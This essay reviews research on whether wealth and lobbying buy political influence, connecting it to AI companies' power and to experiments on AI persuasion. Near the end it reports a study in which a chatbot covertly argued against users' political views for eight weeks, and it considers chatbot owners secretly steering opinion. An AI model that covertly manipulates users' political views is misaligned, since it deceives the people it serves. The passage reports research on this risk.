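The estimates are almost the same in every case. Even where the poor and the affluent differ by 10 points or more, their opinions are so closely correlated that a group with no influence appears to have some. Gilens's method can fail to detect a group's influence, while the corrected methods can produce false positives.

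The invented example has the same problem. Its six adoption rates fit a government that gives both groups equal weight, adding a quarter of a point of adoption for each point of support from either, but also gives a 20-point head start to whatever the affluent like more. They fit this formula just as well, with no head start at all:

Adoption = 15 + 0.75 × affluent support − 0.25 × poor support

Under this formula, the affluent have a great deal of influence, and support from the poor slightly lowers a proposal's chances. No statistical test could distinguish between these two governments using the six rows alone. The choice depends on whether the head start is something to correct for or is itself a result of affluent influence.

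Popular accounts have claimed more than the article does. According to a summary of Enns's interview on the podcast Strength In Numbers, Gilens's method "obscured an underlying relationship of responsiveness to the poor", but Enns's simulations give no reason to assume that such a relationship existed.

### The public and business groups

Because Enns could not separate the income groups with these data, he compared the public as a whole with organized interests. In a model where each variable runs from 0 to 1, the coefficient was 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups such as unions. The difference between the public and business groups was not statistically significant. When he also corrected for random survey error, the public's coefficient was almost twice that of business groups.

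Public opinion is nearly uncorrelated with the positions of business groups (−0.07), so this model can estimate their influence separately. It can't do the same for the general public and the affluent, because their opinions have a correlation of 0.95. A government that listened only to the affluent would still appear to be following the public. The result is good evidence against the idea that business alone decides policy, but it is compatible with most people getting their way only because they happen to agree with the affluent.

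The business coefficient may be the more important one for the four-step argument. AI companies are organized interests, so if business groups have special influence, the argument does not require affluent people to have it too. Companies may sometimes support proposals because they expect them to pass, so the coefficient of 2.37 does not measure only their power. But Enns's criticism of the income-group studies does not suggest that business groups are weak.

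### Is the head start an advantage?

Neither Gilens nor Page seems to have published a reply to the 2026 article, though Enns thanks Gilens for comments on it. Gilens's 2015 response to Enns predates the argument about Simpson's paradox. The closest thing to a public debate about the new article is an exchange on the blog of the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?*

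Gelman accepted the statistical point but doubted that it changed much politically. Policies still took effect more often when the affluent liked them more than others did, and he thought this was close to what people had taken from Gilens all along. He also thought readers had always understood headlines about politicians listening to the rich to mean that the rich had more influence than others, not that others had none.

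Some readers did take them literally. The campaign group RepresentUs, on a page titled *Study: Congress literally doesn’t care what you think*, tells visitors that the opinions of 90% of Americans have "essentially no impact at all". Enns told Gelman that such claims matter because, if they were true, the public could do nothing. He worries that they discourage people from taking part in politics.

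Enns had two answers to the head start itself. He thought it absurd that politicians would compare how much different income groups liked a policy and then follow the difference, since they do not have that information. He also doubted that the head start benefits the affluent. His article gives the example of a proposal to cut Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, by $700 million. Only 17% of the affluent supported it, and only 6% of the poor did. Because support was higher among the affluent, the proposal was one of the policies with better chances of passing, but it is strange to call this an advantage for the affluent when 83% of them did not support the cut.

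But politicians would not need to calculate any differences. If they gave more weight to the affluent, policies that the affluent liked more would do better, as in the formula above. The Medicare example is fair, but it compares policies that the affluent supported equally. They have no obvious reason to prefer one such policy to another, so the comparison can hardly show whether they have an advantage.

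Comparing policies that the poor supported equally is more informative. By Enns's estimates, a policy supported by half the poor had about a 45% chance of taking effect if support among the affluent was at least 10 points higher, and about a 20% chance if it was at least 10 points lower. Most people would call that difference an advantage for the affluent, whatever its cause.

The cause is less clear. By the same estimates, a policy supported by half of the affluent had about a 38% chance of being adopted when the poor liked it less and 24% when the poor liked it more. A government that followed the affluent and ignored the poor would not produce this difference, and politicians are unlikely to have rejected policies because the poor wanted them, so something else was probably working against these policies. Enns cites the political scientist Robert Erikson, who suggested that policies favoured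 by people on lower incomes might face a more difficult political environment. That environment could include business lobbying, the super-rich and politicians' own views. In a comment on Enns's article, the political theorist Terry Bouricius pointed out that nearly all members of Congress are in the top 10% and may share the opinions of their class without responding to anyone.

Gelman and Enns agreed that Gilens's data cannot measure the influence of the super-rich. Enns compared the opinions of the wealthy people in Page, Bartels and Seawright's Chicago-area survey with those of the general public on 66 policy questions, and found a correlation of 0.67. In Gilens's data, the correlation between the middle class and the affluent was 0.94. If both figures apply to the same range of policies, the affluent cannot mathematically resemble the super-rich more than they resemble the middle class.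 This suggests that the affluent are a poor substitute for billionaires, though it doesn't prove it, because the two figures come from different sets of questions.

The best-known evidence for the second step of the four-step argument is much weaker than it seemed, but that evidence was never about AI billionaires.

### Policies that never reach the agenda

Enns's reanalysis is also subject to the limits of the polls that Gilens used. In his comment on Enns's article, Bouricius objected that pollsters mostly ask about topics that political leaders have already promoted.

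A reader of Gelman's blog suggested how the wealthy might control which topics those are. Perhaps a proposal reaches the agenda only if some of the richest 1% support it, and the rich then fight among themselves over the proposals that reach it. The public could win many of these fights and still have no chance of getting anything all of the rich opposed. The reader offered this as a guess based on watching politics.

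There is some evidence that starting from polls matters. *Democracy's Denominator* examined hundreds of issues on the American national agenda between 1947 and 2000 and found that public opinion was mostly unrelated to what the government did. On issues that received a lot of media attention, the relationship was negative. If this is right, Enns's coefficient of 3.11 for the public may reflect the kinds of policies that pollsters ask about. However, a popular proposal may attract attention because it is stuck in Congress, which could explain some of the negative relationship.

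Other research suggests that the public does help to set the agenda. *Who Leads?* describes a strong correlation between the issues Americans consider most important and the share of congressional hearings about them, on subjects including the economy, health and the environment. But the correlation does not show whether Congress was following the public or the public was following Congress, and a hearing on an issue the public considers important might not consider the proposals the public would prefer. For example, Congress could hold many hearings about AI without ever debating whether companies should need a licence to train the most powerful models.

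Missing proposals can also hide the public's power. An AI company might want immunity from lawsuits but never ask for it, because it expects voters to be furious. Public opinion would have stopped the proposal, and Gilens's data would have no record of that either. To find such cases, researchers need evidence about what people in politics did, as well as what the public told pollsters. Enns recommends case studies, field experiments and research that links campaign donations to how legislators behave.

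## Studies of other democracies and reviews of the literature

American candidates depend on private donors to pay for their campaigns. In countries such as Germany and Sweden, campaigns cost much less and public subsidies cover most of the expense. If donations explain why American policy seems to favour the affluent, the bias should be weaker in those countries.

### A review of 25 studies

Mads Elkjær and Michael Klitgaard looked for this difference in *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, using 1,163 estimates from 25 studies. The studies measured how strongly policy, or politicians' votes, responded to different income groups. The rich got a stronger response than the poor in about two-thirds of the comparisons and a weaker one in 12%. They got a stronger response than the middle class in about 60% and a weaker one in about 10%. The remaining comparisons were roughly equal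 or inconclusive.

The bias was no weaker outside the United States. It was almost the same as in American studies when researchers compared the rich with the middle class. When they compared the rich with the poor, policy followed the rich and went against the wishes of the poor in about 70% of foreign results, compared with about 30% of American results. Elkjær and Klitgaard think this difference probably has to do with the statistical models that researchers outside the United States tend to use. The foreign results are therefore weak evidence that Europe is less equal than America, but they do suggest that America is not unusual.

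They also reasoned that if money caused the bias, the bias would be largest on economic policy, where the rich have the most at stake, and on specific policies that few voters follow. Neither difference was statistically significant. However, the specific policies came from opinion polls, so this test, like Gilens's data, misses the details of bills.

The number of estimates makes the review look more conclusive than it is. Each study contributed more than 45 estimates on average, so a flaw in one data set can affect dozens of them.

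### Why the choice of model matters

Researchers can estimate each income group's influence in a separate model or put several groups into one joint model. This choice did more to explain the most extreme results than any other factor in the review. Policy seemed to follow the rich and go against the poor in 59% of comparisons that used joint models, but in only 8% of those that used separate models.

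Suppose, for example, that the opinions of the poor and the affluent vary by the same amount and have a correlation of 0.9. The table gives the coefficients that a researcher with plenty of data would find.

| True influence | Poor, separate model | Affluent, separate model | Poor, joint model | Affluent, joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the affluent, 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Both groups, 0.25 each | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
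| Both groups, 0.25 each, but the survey measures the poor less accurately | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.37 |

Modeling each group separately makes the poor and the affluent look similarly influential even when only the affluent have influence, because the two groups share many opinions. A joint model accounts for this overlap, but it is very sensitive to survey error. In the last row, random error makes up a sixth of the variation in the measured opinions of the poor, which is enough to make the affluent look three times as influential when the two groups have equal influence.

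Errors of this kind are plausible. The political scientist James Stimson, whom Elkjær and Klitgaard cite, pointed out that people with higher incomes tend to know more about politics, so surveys probably measure their opinions more accurately.

Elkjær and Klitgaard tested whether joint models reveal real influence or magnify errors. If they reveal real influence, the results of the two kinds of model should differ less in Europe, where many scholars believe poorer people have more political power. The results differed just as much there. The test assumes that those scholars are right, which is part of what the research is meant to establish, but the finding is some reason to distrust the most extreme results.

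### Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden

Researchers in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden copied Gilens's method, and several of them later combined their data, which covered nearly 2,000 survey questions from 1960 to 2016. They focused on the middle class because politicians who follow the average voter would also seem to neglect the poor.

In separate models that used every question, the coefficient for the middle class was about half that for the affluent, and the coefficient for the poor was about a quarter. When the researchers kept only questions with a preference gap of at least 10 points, responsiveness to the middle class and the poor disappeared. Enns later showed that selecting questions this way can hide a group's influence through Simpson's paradox, which makes the second result unreliable but does not affect the first.

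The researchers also tried keeping every question and using the size of the preference gap to predict adoption:

Adoption = a + g × (affluent support − middle-class support) + m × middle-class support

A positive g is supposed to show a bias towards the affluent. Enns (2026), in *How a Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research*, the supplement to his article, devotes a section to the problems with using preference gaps in this way. Rearranging the formula reveals one of them:

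Adoption = a + g × affluent support + (m − g) × middle-class support

This is the joint model in another form. For governments without any left-wing parties, g was 1.16 and m was 0.30, which makes the coefficient for the middle class −0.86. Taken literally, 10 extra points of middle-class support made a policy almost 9 points less likely to pass. Gilens and Page found a similar result before they corrected for survey error. The European researchers also attributed the negative coefficients in their joint models to survey error, but rewriting the model does not remove that error.

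Their comparison of left-wing and right-wing governments may be more reliable, because a flaw that affected all governments equally would not create a difference between them. In Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden taken together, the estimated bias towards the affluent over the middle class was about 60% smaller when left-wing parties held every cabinet post than when they held none. Norway showed the opposite pattern, though not on economic and welfare policy. Across all four countries, left-wing governments treated income groups more equally on economic and welfare policy before 1998, but not afterwards. Elections seem to have been able to reduce the bias, but electing left-wing governments did not always do so.

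An earlier study of Norway alone tests the campaign money explanation more strictly. Norwegian parties get about two-thirds of their funding from public subsidies, and the country bans political advertising on television. Unions are strong, income inequality is among the lowest in the world, and the median member of parliament has no net wealth.

Policy still favoured the affluent. Among proposals on which support from the affluent and the poor differed by more than 10 points, the chance of adoption rose from 13% to 59% as support among the affluent went from low to high. It rose only from 28% to 33% with the same change among the poor. This comparison also includes only proposals with a preference gap, so Enns's objection applies to it. Across all proposals, support from every income group predicted adoption, but more strongly for higher-income groups.

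Two of the Norwegian results suggest that money matters less in Norway than in the United States. On economic policy, the government responded to the poor as well as the affluent, even when the two groups disagreed. Policy also followed the opinions of highly educated people with low incomes, but not those of people with high incomes and little education, whereas Gilens had found the reverse in the United States. The two countries may therefore have a similar bias for different reasons.

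### Thirty European countries

*The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (Persson and Sundell, 2023) covers about 3,000 policy proposals in 30 European countries between 1978 and 2017. It measures congruence between policy and public opinion, not influence on policy. For each proposal, congruence is the share of an income group that supported it if the government adopted it, or opposed it if the government did not. The main results include all the proposals, not only those on which income groups disagreed.

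On average, policy matched the preferences of 57.1% of the richest fifth, 55.1% of the middle three-fifths and 53.7% of the poorest fifth. The gap between rich and poor was small, but the rich did better in 92% of the years. They were also slightly less likely to want change, so some of their advantage may come from governments' tendency not to change policy. When Persson and Sundell instead counted how often each group's majority got its way, the middle class did best, at 51%, followed by the rich at 48% and the poor at 40%.

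Persson and Sundell then tested four common explanations for the gap between rich and poor: high income inequality, weak campaign finance rules, low union membership and low voter turnout. None had a statistically significant relationship with the gap.

The result for inequality fits poorly with the four-step argument, which implies that political inequality should grow as economic inequality does. However, the models measure changes within each country over time, and inequality in Europe changed far less than some people expect it to change because of AI.

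The test of campaign finance rules is weaker still. Persson and Sundell had data only on whether parties and candidates must disclose donations, which experts rated from 0 to 4. A country could score 4 and still allow unlimited donations. Their estimates are also so imprecise that going from no disclosure to full disclosure might have no effect or might remove most of the gap.

### Who gains from taxes and spending

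*The Political Representation of Economic Interests* (Elkjær and Iversen, 2020) argues that the middle class has more power over taxes and spending than the rich. If the rich were in charge, it would be hard to explain why Western European countries spend almost a third of their national output on social programmes.

Elkjær and Iversen used a simulation to show how researchers could mistake good information for power. In their imaginary country, the middle class alone decides how much the government spends on average, but the government spends more in recessions and less in booms. The rich all understand why and adjust their opinions accordingly. A quarter of the poor and 15% of the middle class think the government should budget like a household and cut back when money is short. When Elkjær and Iversen compared changes in opinion with changes in spending, as Gilens's method does, only the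 rich appeared to have any influence.

They found a similar pattern in data from rich democracies. Short-term changes in social spending followed the opinions of the rich, but its overall level followed those of the middle class. The result for short-term changes is based on only 43 observations. The result for levels relies on a survey question about whether governments should reduce income differences, which is not quite the same as asking how much they should spend.

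Elkjær and Iversen also measured class power without opinion polls, by calculating how much governments took from each class and gave back in benefits and services. In their basic model, the middle class taxes the rich and keeps the proceeds:

Middle-class net income = M + t × (H − ½ × a × t × H)

Here M and H are the pre-tax incomes of the middle class and the rich, t is the tax rate on the rich, and a represents the economic cost of taxation. The best rate for the middle class is 1/a, however rich the rich are. So as inequality grows, the amount the middle class receives should stay at about the same share of rich people's income if the middle class keeps its power, but should fall as a share if greater wealth brings greater political power.

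The share stayed about the same or rose slightly in 18 democracies between 1974 and 2016. Left-wing governments transferred more to the middle class, and inequality between the middle and the top made no clear difference. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that rising wealth automatically weakens democratic control, at least over taxes and benefits.

The United States fits this account less well. In later work, Elkjær and Iversen found that average American income after taxes, benefits and public services grew by 77% between 1980 and 2016, but only by 56% for the middle fifth and 33% for the poorest fifth. In Europe as a whole, both groups roughly kept up with the average. The American exception matters because many of the leading AI companies are American.

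Bartels (2023), in *Measuring Political Inequality*, argues that policy can match a group's wishes without the group having influenced it. He points out that middle-class opinion no longer seems to affect the level of social spending once the analysis accounts for which parties governed. He infers that politicians' own views mattered more than middle-class opinion, while Elkjær and Iversen see the same result as evidence that the middle class gets its way through parties. The analysis covers only 21 countries, too few to settle the question.

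Bartels has a point, because the rich might accept high taxes for their own reasons, such as wanting healthy and educated workers. But if they wanted lower taxes and were becoming more powerful, they should have managed to reduce what they gave up. Elkjær and Iversen's figures make it unlikely that both were true in most of the countries they studied. The figures do not show who would win a dispute over AI safety rules, which could matter a great deal to a few companies without changing anyone's taxes.

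### Campaign money is not the whole explanation

If policy is about as biased in countries with little private campaign money, that money cannot fully explain the bias. Politicians may also share the opinions of well-off voters, as Bouricius suggested members of Congress do. In Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, most members of parliament are university-educated professionals from the top 20 or 30 percent of the income distribution.

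This has mixed implications for the second step of the four-step argument, that wealth buys political influence. Strict limits on donations would not be enough to give everyone an equal say over AI. But if much of the bias comes from politicians' education and social background, a few people becoming vastly richer through AI would not necessarily make it worse.

Similar biases in different countries also don't prove that donations are harmless in the United States. Donations could bias policy there as education does in Norway, which would be consistent with the two countries' different results for income and education. To find out, researchers would need to compare what happens to policy when donations change, as well as the size of the bias in different countries.

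None of the 25 studies in Elkjær and Klitgaard's review measured wealth. Elkjær summarized the review for WEALTHPOL, a research project on wealth and politics, in *What Do We Know About the Link Between Affluence and Political Responsiveness?* He wrote there that he knew of no published study of how political representation varies with asset ownership.

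## What lobbying and political money achieve

To learn what a company gets for its political spending, researchers have to follow lobbyists and donors and see what happens to the policies they care about, which opinion surveys cannot show. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found that 60% of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between the campaigns that succeeded and those that failed.

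### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

The same team had described its methods and early results in a conference paper, *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007). They picked organizations at random from the register of those that lobby Congress, favoring the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each about their most recent issue. This brought in obscure disputes as well as famous ones. After more than 300 interviews, they sorted everyone involved, including public officials, into 214 sides. They checked what each side had achieved by the end of that two-year Congress, and again two years later.

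The average corporation or trade association spent about $1 million on lobbying, while the average union spent about half as much and the average citizens' group less than a fifth as much. Businesses were also more than twice as likely as citizens' groups to have allies among party leaders or White House officials. But no measure of an organization's resources correlated above 0.10 with its success. When two sides competed, the side with more of a given resource won 45% to 56% of the time, depending on the resource.

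Telephone companies failed to persuade Congress to abolish a 3% tax on phone bills, which dated from 1898 and had helped pay for the Spanish-American War. Nearly 100 groups supported them, nobody organized against them, and only two members of the House voted no. But the Senate never took up the bill, and by the next session the budget surplus that would have paid for it was gone. Banks also spent decades trying to restrict credit unions, the non-profit lenders that compete with them. They kept losing, which one bank lobbyist explained by saying that "no one wants to tax mom and pop".

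Leech and colleagues wrote that if money bought influence, the richer side should have won 80% of the time, or at least 60%. Their data are good evidence against an 80% success rate. However, they could make this comparison on at most 65 issues, so the margin of error is about 12 percentage points and the true rate could have been 60%.

### How money can matter without predicting who wins

If opponents always matched each other's spending, researchers would find no relationship between spending and success, even if any side that stopped spending would lose. Something like this matching happened in the dispute over permanent normal trade relations with China. One side had help from the House Democrats' vote-counting operation, and the other had help from the White House, three former presidents and the Republicans in both chambers. Leech and colleagues think each side's efforts prompted the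 other side's allies to join in.

Rich and poor organizations also often work together. The telephone companies paid for the whole campaign against the phone tax, but they recruited consumer groups and Mexican-American organizations that also wanted the tax gone, to make the campaign look more sympathetic. When such a coalition wins, its poorest member succeeds as much as its richest, which weakens any correlation between money and success.

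A campaign that fails to change policy is often a victory for someone who liked the policy as it was, so the 60% failure rate doesn't show that lobbying has little influence. Existing laws reflect the influence of groups that won earlier disputes, and those groups now only have to prevent change. The research organization Animal Ask reviewed the literature and listed several reasons why preventing change is easier than achieving it: legislators have little time, opponents can raise doubts about a change's costs, and the people who control the agenda often have an interest in current policy. Businesses are more likely than advocacy groups to be defending the existing rules. Some of their success may not be due to lobbying, though, since a policy that would have survived anyway makes its defenders look effective.

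In AI policy, the advantage of defending the status quo helps companies that want light rules wherever few rules exist. Once a strict law passes, the same advantage helps the law's supporters, because the companies have to persuade legislators to repeal or override it. Early laws could therefore matter beyond their specific provisions.

Some interests have no lobbyist, and Baumgartner and colleagues missed them because they drew their 98 issues from registered lobbyists. They concluded that the lobbying community reflects elite interests too strongly to change the balance of power much, unless ordinary Americans' concerns become far better represented. Business could have a large advantage in deciding which issues get lobbied on, even if the lobbies that take part are evenly matched.

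Gilens and Page found that interest groups had a clear effect on policy, which seems to conflict with these results. The Sunlight Foundation, in *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox*, suggests that both are right. The 100 businesses and trade associations that spend the most on lobbying account for 37% to 48% of all business lobbying, and 91% of the 2011 group were still in it in 2012. Gilens and Page mostly studied organizations like these, whereas Baumgartner and colleagues included many smaller ones. This may be part of the answer, but Gilens chose most of his groups for their reputation as powerful lobbies, and some of them may have earned that reputation by winning. In 2009, a company could also enter the top 100 by spending about $5 million a year on lobbying, which the biggest technology firms could afford long before the AI boom.

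### Exchange, information and mobilization

Newer studies use experiments and chance events to separate the effect of lobbying from other influences on policy. Garlick, Junk and Brown argue in *How Lobbying Matters* (2025) that this research has produced the evidence of influence that earlier work failed to find. They describe three ways lobbying works: lobbyists exchange money for access and influence, give officials information that changes their positions, and mobilize citizens or other groups.

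*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes a well-known experiment on whether political donations bring access to officials. A political organization asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. Kalla and Broockman randomly chose which offices to tell that the visitors were donors and which to tell only that they were constituents. According to Mic's *A New Experiment Reveals Who Your Congressman Is Really Working For*, 12.5% of the offices that knew the visitors were donors offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4% of the offices that did not know.

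These percentages represent only about a dozen offices in total, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. The offices did not know how much the visitors had given, or to whom. In a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, Kalla and Broockman suggested that if ordinary donors could get extra access so easily, big donors could probably get far more. The experiment does not show that the meetings changed anyone's mind, or why donors got more access. ThinkProgress reported that the researchers acknowledged officials may have hoped for more donations, or may have expected donors to be better informed and more likely to vote.

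Figures in *Conflating Lobbying and PACs*, by Furnas, LaPira and Brock, suggest that only 10% to 12% of politically active organizations both lobbied and made campaign contributions in 1998 and a decade later. But those that did both accounted for about 75% of all lobbying spending. Most groups therefore don't trade donations for access, though the richest ones might. The figures leave out personal donations by executives and employees, which may matter a great deal in an industry with many billionaires.

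Lobbyists who provide information mostly talk to people who already agree with them. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, describe lobbying as a subsidy of research, political intelligence and labour to friendly legislators. One organization that Leech and colleagues interviewed had classified every member of the House by their position on its issue, with 223 firmly against, 131 firmly in favour and 81 in between. It gave the list to its allies so that they knew whom to approach. This help might not change the allies' votes, but it lets them spend more time on one bill and less on another, and a study of votes could easily miss that effect.

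Lobbyists' influence can also show in the wording of legislation. In *Stealth Lobbying*, Amy McKay looks for lobbyists' own language in legislators' proposals, using the health care reform under President Obama as her case. Munger praises this method in a review of the book. The method can detect influence over the details of bills, which studies based on opinion polls miss.

Clients pay lobbyists for connections as well as knowledge. A 2012 study by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office, although they knew as much about policy as before. Leech and colleagues found that businesses employed six times as many recent officials as unions did, and four times as many as citizens' groups did.

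Mobilization does not require much money. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole (2015) randomly chose Michigan legislators to receive calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill, and found that the calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. An effect of that size could decide a close vote but not a lopsided one. This may be one reason lobbying can work on individual legislators and still do little to predict who wins. Companies can also pay for mobilization, as the telephone companies did, but they need people who agree with them.

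### Influence without lobbying

A government may drop a proposed rule because it expects companies to respond by investing elsewhere, even if no company has asked it to. Companies have this structural power without spending money on lobbying. An AI company planning a large data centre, for example, may have it. Animal Ask notes that a company can also gain power from the popularity of its products, since politicians hesitate to take away something that many voters use.

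Structural power is as hard to study as anything else that keeps proposals off the agenda. It works only if the investment could really go elsewhere and voters want that investment. A company can threaten not to build its next data centre, but it cannot move an existing one. In November 2026, voters in dozens of American towns decided that they did not want data centres.

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compares the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands to study when business gets its way. Thousands of people can lose their jobs in a takeover, but the rules rarely get public attention. Political parties therefore mostly left the subject to organized managers, who knew far more about it and to whom legislators tended to defer. Culpepper argued that the managers' influence came from this expertise and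 deference, not from campaign donations. When an issue gets a lot of public attention, politicians have a reason to learn about it and oppose business, and business often loses.

The banks' failure against the credit unions fits this account, because the credit unions had a popular cause that anyone could understand. Animal Ask also notes that researchers have concentrated on controversial issues that get a lot of public attention, where they should expect lobbying to be weakest. This focus can't fully explain the results of Baumgartner and colleagues, whose random sample included obscure issues. But they measured money, which is not the main source of influence in Culpepper's account. A company with few lobbyists may still win if it is the only one that understands the subject.

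In AI policy, the rules on testing models mostly get little public attention, unlike data centres. The officials who write those rules often need the companies' own engineers to explain how the systems work. If Culpepper is right, rules like these are where the public is most likely to lose control, even if it wins every referendum, and that could happen without any increase in the companies' wealth.

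### Why companies spend so little

The economist Gordon Tullock asked why there is so little money in politics when governments have so much to give. Leech and colleagues put federal lobbying at about $2 billion a year and interest groups' campaign contributions at about $500 million per election cycle, while the US government decides how to spend trillions. *The Market for Political Influence* gives an example from 2004, when multinational companies spent $282 million lobbying for the American Jobs Creation Act and saved $88.6 billion in tax.

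Not all of the tax saving is a return on lobbying, because Congress might have passed a similar law anyway. If lobbying paid as well as the tax example suggests, companies should keep spending until an extra dollar brought in only about a dollar. Karam Kang (2016) tried to isolate the effect of lobbying by studying energy companies' lobbying on all federal energy bills in one Congress. Lobbying had a very small effect on a bill's chance of passing, but the bills were worth so much to the companies that the average return was still more than 130%. That return is far lower than the one in the tax example.

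Companies have other reasons to spend little on politics. Hardly any official can deliver a policy alone, so a company cannot simply buy a policy from one of them. A favourable law benefits every firm in an industry, so each firm can gain even if it leaves the lobbying to its rivals. Winning support from allies costs little because they already agree with the company, and quiet politics and structural power may achieve more than donations. Politicians also risk losing votes if they visibly trade an unpopular policy for money.

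Small amounts of political spending can still do great economic damage. *The Market for Political Influence* estimates that competition for political favours costs the United States $480 billion a year (range $340 billion to $630 billion), though any such estimate depends heavily on the economic model used. It also predicts that limits on campaign spending would push very little money into lobbying. This fits Furnas and colleagues' finding that most organizations either lobby or spend on campaigns, but not both. However, the biggest spenders do both and could most easily move money from one to the other.

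Tullock's puzzle is a problem for the four-step argument. Large technology companies could already afford to spend many times more on politics than they do, so a lack of money doesn't limit their influence. Making them ten times richer may not change much if spending another million dollars would achieve little. Extra wealth could still matter for two reasons. If AI laws put far more profit at risk, even a small chance of changing them would justify much more spending. A billionaire who cares about AI policy for personal or ideological reasons also doesn't need a financial return. AI companies and their investors have already put large sums into super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections.

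### Whether AI makes money more persuasive

AI could also make each dollar more effective. Campaigns pay for advertisements and canvassers to win over voters, and AI might do the same work better or more cheaply.

In experiments, AI has shifted people's opinions more than human persuaders have. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. An AI model or a human then tried to persuade them in a text conversation, and they rated the proposal again. The experts competed for cash prizes, and the debaters chose the topics and researched them in advance. The table shows how far each group of humans moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further AI moved it.

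| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

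Another experiment tested behaviour. Participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and talking to AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that giving away part of a pound may be a poor guide to real donations. This objection applies less to the results on opinion, but when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A rich campaign would therefore have to talk to voters shortly before an election, or keep talking to them.

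Hackenburg and colleagues suggest two ways persuasive AI could concentrate power. Those with the most money could buy the best systems, or the companies that build the systems could decide which positions their models will argue for. In the second case, the company would have an advantage even if every campaign could use its model.

Cheap persuasion could also help people without much money. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, wanted to block data centres that lacked local support. His campaign used AI chatbots to text voters, as CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). With chatbots, a campaign too small to hire enough canvassers can hold thousands of conversations a day.

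The difficulty is getting voters to talk to a chatbot. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) points out that people have to receive a message before they can accept it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in survey experiments with 19,145 people that chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, but a viewer can absorb an advertisement without replying to it. Publishing AI-written messages instead gives up some of the persuasive effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

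Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that only 1.7% of the voters whom one campaign texted with AI in 2026 responded. Even if every voter who responded had moved by 21 points, about the largest effect any experiment has found, the average shift among all the voters texted would be less than 0.4 points. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms but did worse than the polls predicted. This is weak evidence that the advertisements had little effect, since many other things affect elections and Republicans might have done even worse without them.

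The owner of a popular chatbot could try to influence the political views of the millions of people who already talk to it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this kind of influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, giving 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some, it secretly argued against their opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the one open conversation moved it by 21.

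The larger figure is of limited use for a rich actor without a chatbot, because the experiment supplied the conversation and a campaign would have to persuade voters to have one. The smaller figure is more relevant to a chatbot's owner, but it probably still overstates the effect on a whole electorate. The chatbot argued against each participant's existing view, whereas an owner who wanted to defeat an AI law would gain only by changing the minds of the law's supporters. If they made up half the users, the average shift across all users would be about half a point.

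Half a point could still decide a close referendum, and an owner might try for much longer than eight weeks. But hiding the attempt from employees, researchers and users would be dangerous, for very little gain. An owner who argued openly might move more people, but they would know who was talking to them and could stop listening. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive by at least 2 points on each of the 60 British policy issues tested. To protect voters, a legislature could require companies to disclose this intent, if it passed the law before the companies had a reason to fight it.

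## How AI could concentrate wealth, and the figures so far

AI could concentrate wealth in three ways. If machines do more of the work, more of a country's income goes to the machines' owners. If frontier models cost too much for most firms to build, the few that can afford them may earn high profits for many years. People who already own assets can reinvest their returns, so their share of all wealth may keep growing. In the United States, workers' share of income is at a record low and the largest fortunes have grown very quickly, but both trends began long before the AI boom.

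### From wages to capital

National income goes partly to labour, as wages and benefits, and partly to capital, as profits, interest and rent. Suppose the richest 1% of people own 35% of a country's capital and earn 8% of its wages. Their share of national income is then:

0.35 × capital's share + 0.08 × labour share

If 40% of income goes to capital, the richest 1% receive 18.8% of all income. If AI raises capital's share to 70%, they receive 26.9%, even though they own no more of the capital than before.

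The other 99% might still be better off. Their share of national income falls from 81.2% to 73.1%, so they gain if AI makes the economy at least 12% larger. If it were 12% larger, the richest 1% would have about 60% more income. The four-step argument can therefore apply even if AI makes no one poorer, because it requires only that the richest have much more to spend on politics.

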